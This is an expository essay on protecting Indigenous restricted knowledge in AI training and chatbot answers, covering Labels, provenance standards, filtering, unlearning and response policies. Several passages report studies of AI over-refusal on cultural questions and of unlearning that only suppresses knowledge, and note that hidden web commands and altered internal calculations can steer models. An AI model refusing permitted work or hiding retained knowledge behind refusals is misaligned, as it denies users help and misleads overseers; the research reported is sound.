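The best-known way to mark such material is a set of tags from Local Contexts, an organisation that Jane Anderson founded in 2010 with Kimberly Christen, one of the creators of Mukurtu. Communities use its Labels to state their own rules, while institutions and researchers use its Notices to flag that a community may have rights or interests in something.

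Local Contexts' *Labels* sorts the labels into three groups. Provenance Labels identify who has cultural authority over the material, Protocol Labels describe customs about access, and Permission Labels list uses that the community generally accepts. A guide from the University of Oregon lists 20 Traditional Knowledge Labels, including ones for seasonal material, material restricted to women or to men, and non-commercial use. A separate set of Biocultural Labels covers data about plants, animals and environments.

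None of the 20 Labels is about AI training. A company might argue that a non-commercial Label allows it to train a research model, or that a model is not a "use" of any one text. A community that objects to training should therefore say so in the Label's description, which it can rewrite, unlike the icon.

Only a community account can apply Labels, and an authorised representative must first confirm the account, so an Indigenous researcher cannot apply them alone. Local Contexts does not ask whether a government recognises the community, and it also accepts self-governing local communities that do not call themselves Indigenous. Choosing and approving Labels can take a few weeks or a few months. If a community declines to label something, the system shows "No Labels Pending". Developers should not take this as permission, since the community may have declined for other reasons.

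Institutions have needed a subscription to use Notices since 2025, but individual researchers can use them for free. Users cannot change the wording. They can apply three of the Notices before anyone has consulted the community. These three flag possible rights in traditional knowledge, possible rights in biological data, and missing or wrong attribution, and they often serve as placeholders until a community adds its Labels. Other Notices require the community's involvement from the start. The strictest is Local Contexts' *Withholding*, which means that nobody should ever reproduce the item or publish existing photographs of it. A developer who finds an image with this Notice in a training set should remove it without waiting for further instructions.

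Local Contexts calls Labels and Notices "extra-legal mechanisms". A community does not need to own the copyright to use a Label, and according to Mukurtu it can even label works in the public domain. Labels can therefore apply to material that no licence can cover, but for the same reason a developer does not break the law merely by ignoring one. A visible Label could still support a claim for breach of confidence, because it is evidence that the developer was warned. An archive can also require its users to follow Labels, which may bind people who accept its terms.

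Local Contexts' *TK Secret / Sacred (TK SS)* Label offers a template for secret material that is already circulating openly, stating that it "was never free, public, or available for everyone". The community uses the Label to ask readers to think again, but the page stays open. A searchable tag could also help someone who wants to collect secret material. Where the site owner is willing, it is better to take the text down than to label it.

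### How Labels travel with data

Software can act on a Label only if it can find it. DataCite registers permanent identifiers for research data and keeps a record for each dataset. Its *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* explains how to include Labels in these records. The repository puts the Label's full text in the rights field, along with a short code for the type of Label and a link to the community's entry on the Local Contexts Hub. A developer could then search the records for these codes and set aside every match. A repository may also give only the link, and the developer's software then has to follow it to find out which Labels apply.

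Ocean Networks Canada's *Empowering Indigenous Communities in Data Governance Through Local Contexts* describes a pilot that adds Labels to DataCite records and to ISO 19115, a standard for describing geographic data. The pilot used the organisation's own data and a "mock community". It could show partners how the system works, but not whether people who download the data would follow the Labels.

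An institution can connect its website to the Hub, so that the site updates when a community changes a Label, or it can download a fixed copy of the Label. A training set is always a fixed copy, so if a community withdraws permission for commercial use a month after the crawl, the developer's files still have the old Label, if they have one at all. A careful developer would store the Hub's identifier with each item and use it to check for Label changes before every training run.

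This does not help with files separated from their records. A crawler that copies a PDF does not automatically copy its catalogue entry, and many training sets keep little more than the text, its web address and a date. The researcher's copy in the example never had a catalogue entry.

Some conditions also make no sense for pre-training, even when the Label stays attached to the material. Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* Label is for material that people traditionally hear at a particular time of year. The only way to respect it in pre-training is to leave the material out. A community that wants to share seasonal stories through a chatbot could keep them in its own archive, and the chatbot could check the Label and the date before fetching one.

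### The IEEE standard on provenance

Labels work best when databases describe the origin of their contents in the same way. In November 2025 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published a standard for this purpose, IEEE 2890-2025. It is a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, including information that helps those peoples govern its current and future uses. According to its abstract, it covers what to record, when and where to disclose it, what format to use, and the possible limits on recognising provenance (IEEE, 2025).

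In Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world's* (2025), Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, said that provenance should show where data came from, how it moved and how it may have changed. The standard covers old collections as well as new data. Its definition of "data actors" includes devices, applications and algorithms, but it holds the humans in charge responsible for them, so a company could not meet the standard by blaming an automated crawler for losing a record of origin.

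As a recommended practice, the standard is voluntary, and a complete provenance record does not give anyone permission to use the data. The standard is useful because a community, archive or public funder can now cite it by number in a contract instead of writing its own requirements. Developers could do the same in contracts with companies that sell them data. The group made the standard free to download for at least the first year.

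### Opt-out signals on the web

Most web pages have no such record, but site owners can tell crawlers not to visit. For decades they have done this with robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. It was not designed to distinguish between crawling for a search engine and crawling for AI training.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences. According to StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*, the group is to produce a vocabulary for these preferences, ways to attach them through robots.txt or the headers that a server sends with a page, and a method for reconciling conflicts between them. The vocabulary was still a draft in August 2026. Keller and Thomson (2026) warned in *AI Preference Vocabulary* that its contents did not reflect the group's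 consensus. The group's notes record that it removed contested terms about search and AI output and is not creating any technical means of enforcement.

In the example, only the university, not the community, could add a signal to the researcher's page, because whoever runs a site controls its signals. Often that is a museum, a missionary society or someone who copied the text from one of them. The signals also apply to web addresses, so they can't single out a restricted passage quoted in a long article. An archive that blocks AI crawlers from its whole site also excludes material that a community wanted to share. In the European Union, a valid opt-out by the copyright holder has legal force, but elsewhere companies mostly decide for themselves whether to comply.

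Developers could extend these signals to unmarked copies with software they already have. Before training, they usually search for duplicate texts and delete the extras. They could apply the strictest marking on any copy to all of them, so that the archive's Label would also exclude the researcher's unmarked page. Instead of the story itself, the archive could supply a fingerprint, a code computed from the text that lets a developer find matches without reading the words. Simple fingerprints fail if someone has changed a comma, so the archive would need a type that tolerates small edits, though it would still miss translations and retellings.

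### Detecting Indigenous knowledge in text

If text is unmarked and has no known duplicate, the remaining option is to filter it by its wording. *IKTRACE* shows roughly what such a filter can do, although its makers at Carleton University in Canada built it to find Indigenous knowledge in research papers for communities to review, not to clean training data.

They first developed a taxonomy, a structured list of subjects, with Inuit partners. At a workshop in Cambridge Bay in January 2024, Inuit participants and researchers talked about muskoxen, which are important to the region's culture and economy. The conversations produced terms for land, food, law, language and health, and both groups kept revising the list until December 2025. The list has nine domains, and Inuit partners defined its terms in their own frame of reference.

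The researchers then ran three kinds of software over 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, totalling about 31,000 pages. One picked out names of peoples, organisations, places and types of knowledge. Another turned each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and looked for sentences close in meaning to a set of sample terms. The third used a language model to fill in a form with ten fields, such as "Inuit law" and "traditional territory".

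An expert who works closely with Indigenous partners reviewed a fifth of the names that the first program found and accepted 94.87 per cent of them. Three experts checked 105 of the more than 6,500 matches from the search by meaning and judged that 68, or 65 per cent, were in the right category. The language model sometimes invented or misattributed relationships. Community members had not yet checked the results, but the team planned this as the next step.

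These figures measure how often the software was right when it flagged something, but not how much it missed, which matters more to a community with a secret to protect. The software also detects what a text is about, not whether the knowledge in it is restricted. Its taxonomy includes kayaks, drumming, feasts, wildlife management and self-determination, and the documents include government studies of contaminants in traditional foods. A filter that deleted every match would remove information that Inuit might want an AI health tool to have.

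A filter for restricted knowledge itself would be harder to build. Developers normally train a filter on examples of what it should catch, but most engineers have no right to see these examples. A community could train or run the filter on its own computers and send the developer only a list of documents to exclude.

### What a good filter does to 10 million documents

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. In another invented example, a training set has 10 million documents, of which 1,000 contain restricted knowledge. A filter catches 90 per cent of the restricted documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

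| | Restricted | Permissible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
| Kept | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter removes about 111 permissible documents for each restricted one and still misses 100 restricted documents. A stricter filter could catch some of those 100, but it would delete even more permissible text.

A filter for Indigenous knowledge that wrongly removes 1 per cent of permissible documents can remove a much larger share of those by or about Indigenous peoples. It is most likely to make mistakes on texts that resemble Indigenous knowledge, such as an Indigenous novelist's essay, a tribal newspaper or a community's own language lessons. Suppose 200,000 of the permissible documents are by or about Indigenous peoples, and half of the wrong flags fall on them. The filter would delete 49,995 of these, or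 about a quarter, but only about half of one per cent of the other permissible documents. The model would then learn about these peoples disproportionately from texts the filter did not flag, which might include a lot of tourist advertising and old adventure fiction.

Filters in current use appear to make uneven mistakes of this kind. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guardrails (programs that check what a finished model receives or produces). They used English sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It also flagged 99.3 per cent of sentences mentioning Central Americans.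 In a sample of 500 sentences, two human annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged.

Those flag rates come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates for ordinary web text would be much lower. The annotators were two linguistics students, and the study did not look at Indigenous peoples as a group. The study still gives developers a good reason to measure whose text a filter removes before using it. The same filters often missed private information, which they were not built to find, so developers cannot assume that ordinary cleaning also protects restricted knowledge.

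People could check the flagged documents before anyone deletes them, but checking the 100,890 documents in the invented example would take about 5,000 hours at three minutes each. It is far better to search only where restricted material is likely to be. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 restricted documents are among 50,000 pages from known archives, old ethnographies and sites that copy them. Running the same filter only on those pages would catch 810 restricted documents and wrongly flag 491 others. Reviewers with the right to read the material could check all 1,301 in about 65 hours. The developer would miss 190 restricted documents instead of 100, but would keep nearly all the Indigenous writing that the broader search would delete.

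### What a developer can do after training

If a model has already been trained on restricted text, the developer can retrain it without that text, try to make it unlearn the text, block output that reproduces it, or withdraw the model.

| Remedy | What changes | What remains | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the text | All the weights | Old copies, and any copies of the text that nobody found | Whoever has the training data and enough computing power |
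| Unlearning | Some or all of the weights | Often much of what the model learned, in a form that people can recover | Anyone with the weights, though the result is hard to verify |
| Blocking outputs | Only the software around the model | All the weights | Whoever runs the model |
| Withdrawing the model | Access to it | Copies that others downloaded, and models they built from it | The host, for its own copies |

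Retraining is the only one of the four methods that reliably removes the text's influence, and for a large model it can cost millions of dollars. But developers regularly train new models anyway, so leaving the text out of the next one costs almost nothing extra if the developer has kept a list of what to exclude. The community may have to wait months for the new model, and the old one stays in use in the meantime.

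*Unlearning* methods try to get the same result without retraining from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the word too loosely. They define unlearning in terms of a training set and an exactly specified part of it, called the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the new model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the rest of the training set. A model that refuses to discuss the text in the forget set, or gives a false answer instead, does not meet this test.

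The definition matters because a model can stop repeating a text and still use what it learned from it. A speech recogniser that had unlearned its te reo recordings would transcribe te reo only as well as a version never trained on them. If it had only stopped repeating phrases from the recordings, it could still transcribe the language, and a company could still sell that service. Yoon and colleagues point out that many tests check only whether the model fails to give the expected answer, so a model that refuses everything can get an excellent score.

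Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how long unlearning lasts. They applied several standard unlearning methods to two open models, with six and seven billion parameters, and then briefly trained them again. With one method at its strongest setting, the smaller model's accuracy on the forget set, the material it was supposed to forget, fell from 78.9 to 66.2 per cent. Its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell by a similar amount, from 65.5 to 52.7 per cent. After a single round of training on the forget set, accuracy on that set returned to about 77 per cent. The researchers concluded that the methods had mostly suppressed the information without erasing it.

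Someone who retrains a model on the forget set already has the forgotten texts, so this result alone would not worry a community much. But Xu and colleagues also found that training on other data, even unrelated data, could restore the information, though more slowly. A company that adapts an open model for customer service might bring back a restricted story without having seen it. Yoon and colleagues cite other studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material by rewording a question, asking in another language, or compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware.

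Repeated requests cause further trouble. When Xu and colleagues tried to make the models forget up to 100 sets of data, one after another, performance often collapsed on everything. Communities will send their requests at different times, so a developer may face this situation. The researchers did find one case of targeted forgetting that they could not reverse, which suggests that better methods are possible.

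*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a more exact approach, which deletes data from models with billions of parameters by replaying the training run without it. A developer can do this only if it kept a precise record of the run, and replaying takes little compute only if the deleted text came late in training. A company that expects removal requests could therefore train on archives and other sensitive sources last.

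### The request to remove Māori from Whisper

The Hugging Face discussion of Whisper's te reo audio began as a removal request from mmitchell, who proposed working with Māori to clarify how people may use their data, and retraining and re-releasing every version of Whisper without Māori data. mmitchell described the request as an attempt, probably a botched one, to follow the spirit of *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship).

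The request appeared on the page for a small English-only version of Whisper because more people downloaded that version than any other. A Hugging Face employee, Sanchit Gandhi, explained that the Māori audio had been used to train the multilingual versions. OpenAI had released all 11 of its Whisper models but not the recordings used to train them. Without those recordings, no one outside OpenAI could repeat the training with one language left out, including Hugging Face, which only hosts copies of the models.

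Gandhi then suggested a way to stop Whisper from writing Māori. Before transcribing, Whisper predicts a marker for the recording's language, and the marker guides the words that follow. A programmer can set the logarithm of the Māori marker's probability to minus infinity, which makes the probability zero, so Whisper never chooses Māori as the language. This takes about a line of code because the software that runs the model already has an option for banning particular markers.

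This suggestion was helpful for someone who wants a transcription service without Māori, but it does not remove anything from the model. The ban takes effect after the model has done its calculation and before the software picks the next marker, so the weights that OpenAI trained on te reo are unchanged. Anyone who downloads Whisper can leave out the extra line, and Māori transcription works again. The restricted version would also have to label a te reo recording as some other language, and might still write down recognisable Māori words. Yoon and colleagues classify such measures separately from unlearning because these measures filter a model's output without changing what it has learned.

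Blocking is more useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users cannot edit the company's software. It can also start the same day. The company still has to decide what to block, and communities seldom want a whole language banned. Blocking the Māori language would have taken transcription away from Māori who chose to use Whisper, while OpenAI kept both the recordings and the model. Retraining without Māori data would also have taken transcription away from those users, so consulting Māori, as mmitchell proposed, should have come first.

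### Handling a removal request

Withdrawing a model affects all its users, so it is hard to justify over one text that the company can block and leave out of the next version. It is easier to justify when the model is made largely from the disputed material, as with a synthetic voice copied from one speaker. Withdrawal achieves least for a model with open weights, so the best time to remove restricted material from such a model is before release.

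Suppose the community in the first example discovers that a company's chatbot can recite the women's story. The company should immediately stop the chatbot from reciting it, delete the file from its training sets, and add a fingerprint of the file to a permanent exclusion list. It should tell the community which models used the file and whether anyone else received the data or the weights. If it offers to try unlearning, it should explain that the effect may not last and agree on a test with the community in advance.

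The company also has to ask the community before doing some of this work. Most unlearning methods need the forbidden text because the software uses it to adjust the model, and an output filter may need a copy for comparison. An engineer trying to remove the story could read it dozens of times. The community may prefer to supply the fingerprint and to have women who are entitled to hear the story check whether the model can still reproduce it.

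## What a model should say about restricted knowledge

Some restricted text is likely to get through even careful filtering of training data, and a chatbot that searches the web can fetch more. The developer therefore also has to decide how the model should respond when a user asks for such material, and the options go beyond answering or refusing.

### Five possible responses

The simplest option is for the model to answer in full. People who are entitled to the knowledge get it without explaining themselves, and no company decides what anyone may learn. OpenAI moved toward this position on controversial subjects in early 2025, when it endorsed the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm. But a model can discuss a ceremony without reciting its secret words, so someone could accept the principle and still oppose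 reciting them. A full answer also reaches people whom custom excludes. If the words are already in print, the case for repeating them depends on whether past disclosure ends a restriction, which the two sides dispute.

A model could also answer in full and add the source and the community's restrictions, so that the user learns how reliable the text is and who may hear it. It is better to state the restrictions first and ask whether the user wants to continue. Otherwise, a man could read a song before learning that it is for women. Australian broadcasters similarly warn viewers when a programme includes images of Aboriginal people who have died. Such a warning helps people who want to avoid the material, but it does little to protect a secret, because anyone can choose to continue.

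If a model repeats only what a community publishes, the community decides what to share, and the user often still gets everything they need. The model should look this material up, because its weights don't record whether words came from the community's website or a missionary's diary. Some communities publish nothing, however. The rule is also good for the words of a ceremony but bad for a community's history or politics, because a council's website is unlikely to describe the council's failings.

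If a model directs the user to the community, people there can ask questions a chatbot cannot, and may offer something better than what the user wanted. But a popular chatbot could send thousands of people to a language office with two staff. A referral can also become a polite way of not helping. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar danger in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this is not in the person's interest, may come to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs in other situations too. Training a model to say "ask an elder" about everything could have the same effect.

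Declining also keeps a secret, even where the community has published nothing and has no office to contact. Its main drawback is over-refusal, or declining requests that the model could properly have answered. A model that declines every request containing the word "sacred" would refuse to explain a ceremony that the community invites tourists to watch. Users may then turn to a less accurate and less respectful source.

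How a model should combine these responses depends on the material. For secret or sacred knowledge, it can withhold the content, share what the community has published about it, and say whom to ask. If the knowledge comes with a condition that users can follow themselves, such as telling a story only in winter, the model can state the condition first. Material that a community has published for everyone needs only an accurate answer that credits the community.

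### A model cannot check who is asking

Unlike an elder, a chatbot can judge who is asking only from what they type, and anyone can claim to be an initiated woman of a particular clan.

When outsiders greatly outnumber members, a model that accepts every claim of membership can give restricted knowledge mostly to outsiders, even if few of them lie. Suppose that in one year 100 entitled members and 20,000 outsiders ask a chatbot for a restricted song, and 2 per cent of the outsiders falsely say they are members. The model would give the song to all 100 members and to 400 outsiders. The share of false claims would probably rise once people learned that lying worked.

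Even a user who belongs to a community may not be entitled to its restricted knowledge. The Druze are a religious minority of roughly a million people, most of whom live in Syria, Lebanon and Israel. Only initiated Druze, women as well as men, study the religion's scriptures, and most Druze are not initiated. A user who truthfully says "I am Druze" has therefore not shown that custom allows them to read these texts.

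Asking users to prove that they are entitled to restricted knowledge might do more harm than it prevents, because a company would have to collect records of their ethnicity, religion, gender and ceremonial status. Some governments and armed groups would want those records. Gunmen killed many Druze civilians in southern Syria in July 2025, and a list of Druze chatbot users there would endanger everyone on it.

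Having the community check users' identities is safer than leaving this to the model. A chatbot on a platform like FirstVoices or Mukurtu could search only the files that the community has opened to the logged-in member, so the model would never have to verify anyone's identity. This works only if the model did not also learn the restricted text in training.

General chatbots have no such arrangement, so they should not release secret material based on what users claim about themselves. They also have no reason to accuse anyone of lying. A model can say that it cannot check these claims and gives everybody the same answer.

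### Refusals that give something away

Sometimes the existence or location of a thing is part of the secret, and a model can reveal it by refusing to answer. If a user asks about ten waterholes and the model describes nine but declines to discuss the tenth, the user has learned which one matters. Someone could find a burial ground or a store of ceremonial objects in the same way.

Intelligence agencies deal with this problem by refusing to confirm or deny whole categories of claims, whether or not there is anything to hide. A model could do the same by declining in every case to say whether a waterhole has ceremonial importance, unless the community has published the answer. It could still describe the water, the road and the wildlife at all ten.

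The wording of a refusal also matters. "I can't share that song because it is secret" confirms that the song exists and suggests that the model contains it. Both may be false, since a model sometimes refuses because of the topic alone. "I don't provide the words of ceremonial songs unless the community has published them" reveals less and is more accurate. If the community openly says that the song exists, the model can say so too.

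Broad rules of this kind withhold some harmless information. They are justified for locations that looters could use and for texts that are secret by custom, but would be excessive for recipes, greetings or the names of public festivals.

### When a community's rules conflict or change

In the 1990s, a group of Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, saying it would damage a place connected with secret women's knowledge. A federal minister banned the bridge in 1994, relying on a report whose confidential appendices were for women only. Other Ngarrindjeri women said they had never heard of this knowledge. The women who said they held it declined to give evidence to a state royal commission, which concluded in 1995 that the knowledge was a fabrication. In 2001, after the bridge had opened, Justice von Doussa, who had also decided *Bulun Bulun*, said in a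 related case that he was not satisfied that anyone had made it up.

A user who asks a model whether the women's knowledge was genuine deserves this history, including both findings and the disagreement among Ngarrindjeri women. The model can give it without revealing anything from the appendices. It should neither present the commission's conclusion as final nor omit it because one side finds it offensive. The case also shows that keeping a secret can harm the people who keep it, because outsiders may decide that there was nothing to protect.

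Rules also change over time. In many Aboriginal communities, people avoid a dead person's name and image during a mourning period that may last months or years, after which the family may allow their use again. A model trained during the mourning period could keep avoiding the name long after the family had stopped, and one trained before the death would use it when it should not. Searching the community's own pages before answering helps with both problems, if the community keeps them up to date.

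If two bodies within a community have published different rules, the model should say so and name both bodies. For secret content, it should follow the stricter rule until the disagreement is settled, since nobody can take back a disclosure. Following the stricter rule is less reasonable for ordinary information, because one objector could then stop everyone else from talking about their own culture.

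### When someone needs the facts

Xhosa custom in South Africa forbids men to tell outsiders what happens at the initiation schools where young men undergo circumcision. Hundreds of initiates have died in the past two decades, many of them at illegal schools, from causes such as infection and dehydration. If a mother asks for help because her son has come home from initiation with a fever, a good answer would tell her the signs of sepsis and where to take him, and leave out the ritual instructions, which she doesn't need. A model that treated the whole subject as restricted could contribute to a death.

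In most emergencies, the model can separate the medical or legal facts from the ceremony in this way. One exception is when someone has swallowed a poisonous plant preparation and a doctor needs to know what was in it. The model should then say what it knows, because few communities would want their members to die to keep a recipe secret, and nobody has time to ask.

Criticism raises a harder problem, because the people who impose secrecy may benefit from it. The Church of Scientology, which some governments recognise as a religion and others do not, keeps its upper-level teachings confidential, and members usually pay large sums to reach them. When former members and other critics posted some of the texts online in the 1990s, the church sued over copyright and trade secrets. Someone deciding whether to join has a strong interest in knowing what the teachings are before paying for them, and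 a model that declined to summarise them would protect the church's income as well as its beliefs.

The Druze also keep their scriptures from outsiders, but they do not seek converts, so nobody outside has to decide whether to join or pay. The secrecy has served partly as protection against persecution. But a model shouldn't refuse to discuss the Druze, because outsiders have spread false stories about them for centuries and a refusal would leave those stories uncorrected. It can describe their history and the beliefs they discuss openly, such as reincarnation, and say that the scriptures are for initiates. It can also mention that scholars have published translations, without reciting them.

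Comparing the two religions suggests that a developer should ask who is worse off because of the secret. People who may be harmed, cheated or punished because of it have a claim to the relevant facts. If secrecy only leaves an outsider curious, the community's wishes should usually prevail. A company should judge harm carefully, because it can easily persuade itself that any minority practice it dislikes is harmful.

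### What developers have published about model behaviour

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Microsoft published its rulebook in September 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. A request for a restricted song will often be such a situation.

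OpenAI's new Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), which compares the August and October versions in detail, adds that those affected include people who appear in a piece of work or rely on its results, as well as the user.

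A community could reasonably argue that it is among the people affected when a model recites its song. But the principle does not specify whose norms are relevant. An archivist's professional norms may require following cultural protocols, while an investigative journalist's may favour publishing what powerful people want hidden. 日本時事新聞 lists no changes that concern knowledge a community holds in common.

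The Spec's privacy rule comes closer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for one audience may be unsuitable for another. In the Spec's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Customs about restricted knowledge similarly depend on who is listening. But the pregnant woman is the user and the information is hers, whereas when a stranger asks for a song, the community it belongs to is not part of the conversation.

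Communities are also missing from OpenAI's "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its adjustable rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally defaults that context can override. Text on a web page has no authority, so that strangers can't control the model by hiding commands in websites. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found this order fundamentally unchanged.

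If a chatbot fetches a page with a Traditional Knowledge Label that restricts the text to women, the 2025 Spec unfortunately treats the Label as information about the page, with no force as an instruction. The Spec lets a higher-ranking instruction give such text authority, so a museum that builds a guide on one of OpenAI's models could tell the guide to follow every Label it finds. OpenAI could do the same for all its products, which would probably help communities more than another general statement about respect.

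OpenAI said in March 2026 that it does not want models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company could use the same reasoning to avoid taking any position on restricted knowledge, although answering every request is itself a position that favours whoever asks. The company could also follow a community's published restriction without judging whether the custom is good, much as a library respects a donor's conditions.

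In the October text, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also warns against paternalism and says a model should help users reflect on consequences they may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. That supports telling a user about a restriction before answering. It is less clear what the model should do if the user still wants the song, because the approach assumes the choice is mainly the user's.

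Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and criticise a "refuse-if-in-doubt" approach to helping. They accept firm rules where errors are severe, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Secret material arguably meets all three conditions. Disclosure can't be undone, a model can't verify who is asking, and users have an incentive to falsely claim community membership if that gets them the text. For most other cultural questions, judgment seems the better choice.

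Anthropic also gives its models supplementary guidelines on specific subjects, such as medical advice and cybersecurity. A short guideline on restricted knowledge could tell models to withhold secret content no matter who asks, follow Labels, answer freely about public matters, and make an exception when someone's safety depends on the answer. Communities should help write it and choose the examples.

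Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

### Two studies of how models handle culture

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on the customs they can describe. The researchers collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories, using websites, software and expert checks. One taboo is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, because it implies that his wife is unfaithful.

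For each of three languages (English, Chinese and Spanish), the researchers wrote 6,889 direct questions about the taboos, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. Another 4,415 "trap" questions hid a taboo in an innocent-sounding request. A further 4,547 tested whether models were too cautious by describing situations where the taboo did not apply, such as giving the hat to someone in Saudi Arabia.

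Models gave an offensive or harmful answer to between 63 and 92 per cent of the trap questions, depending on the model and language. They were too cautious in 9 to 48 per cent of the situations where no taboo applied. (These ranges come from He and colleagues' full results; their text gives slightly narrower ones, 63.7 to 92.2 and 9.0 to 47.0 per cent.) Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least likely to be too cautious, but it gave offensive or harmful answers to 82 to 90 per cent of the trap questions. PolyLM, a weaker model, did badly on both measures, so more cautious models do not always give fewer offensive answers.

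In 64 to 76 per cent of all cases, GPT-4o-mini identified a taboo when asked directly but broke it in the trap question. Qwen3-8B did so in 49 to 63 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will protect a restricted song just because it can explain the restriction.

Training Qwen3-8B only on safe answers to trap questions reduced its violation rate from 67.5 to 22.0 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions also fell, from 75.6 to 69.0 per cent, because it began to overreact to sensitive words. Adding questions from a worldwide survey of people's values to the training reduced this problem. A developer that trains a model to protect restricted knowledge should likewise include many requests that the model ought to answer.

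The other study, *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, is about what refusals hide. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of these, 29 were on subjects that safety training often targets, such as attitudes to gay people or domestic violence, and 47 were on harmless subjects, such as the importance of family.

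Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The gap was largest, at 37.6 percentage points, for ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, while GPT-5 had almost no gap. This suggests that over-refusal on cultural subjects comes from how developers train a model and can be avoided.

When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities it gave each possible answer. For sensitive questions, these matched the surveys better than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the average response. They call this an "alignment veto", because training had blocked the answer without removing what the model had learned. The difference is small, and it did not hold on average across a wider set of 222 questions.

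Researchers have switched refusals on and off by changing a model's internal calculations. A user with enough skill could do the same to an open-weights model, so refusals are not a reliable way to protect restricted text in one.

In the study, models matched Palestinian survey answers better than those of any other country, yet they also refused questions about Palestinians most often. Training a model to avoid discussing Indigenous ceremonies could similarly hide accurate, public information about the peoples it describes best. The researchers take no position on what a model should say about these subjects, but point out that nobody outside the companies was asked.

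Neither study tests whether models disclose restricted knowledge. The taboos are points of etiquette that anyone may learn, and the survey answers are opinions people gave to interviewers. Most of the models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

A developer could test disclosure without exposing a real secret. A community could write some harmless decoy songs, mark them with its usual Labels, and put them on a private test site. Testers claiming to be different people would then ask a chatbot with access to the site for the decoys' lyrics. They would also ask about songs the community had published. The developer should report both how often the chatbot revealed a decoy and how often it refused a public song, so that a chatbot cannot pass by refusing everything.

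### Four people ask for the same song

Suppose a community has a ceremonial song that only initiated adults may hear. An ethnographer published the words in a book in the 1920s, and copies are online. On its website, the community confirms that the song exists, describes the public part of the ceremony, asks visitors not to make recordings, and gives an address for its cultural office.

Four people ask a general chatbot for the words to the song. A tourist plans to watch the public part of the ceremony. A teacher wants a class of ten-year-olds to sing the song. A woman says she is an initiated member who lives far from home and has lost touch with her family. A historian is writing about how the ethnographer got his material. The table shows what each would get if the chatbot used only one kind of response.

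| Response | Tourist | Teacher | Self-described member | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Words meant only for initiates | A song the children may not hear | The words at once, as would anyone making the same claim | The text to quote |
| Answer with source and restrictions | The words and the rule against hearing them | A warning, but after reading the song | The ethnographer's version, which may be wrong | The text and a reference |
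| Only what the community publishes | Everything needed for the visit | Accurate material for a lesson, without the song | Little she does not already know | The community's account, but little about the ethnographer |
| Referral to the community | A slow reply to a simple question | Perhaps a speaker or a song for children | Someone who can check and teach her | Possible permission, and new information |
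| Refusal | No help, even with the rules for visitors | No lesson | The same treatment as a stranger, with no next step | No help with research on a published book |

The chatbot should withhold the words from all four, so that nobody gains by inventing a story. It can still help each of them in a different way.

The tourist needs the published information about the ceremony, including the request not to record it. The chatbot can add that the words are for initiated people, and it doesn't need to send the tourist to the cultural office.

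The chatbot should tell the teacher about the restriction before she plans the lesson, since she probably doesn't know about it. It could then find songs that this community or another has published for children, and suggest that she ask the office whether it has anything for schools. If she wants to teach a lesson on why some songs are not for everyone, the chatbot can help with that too.

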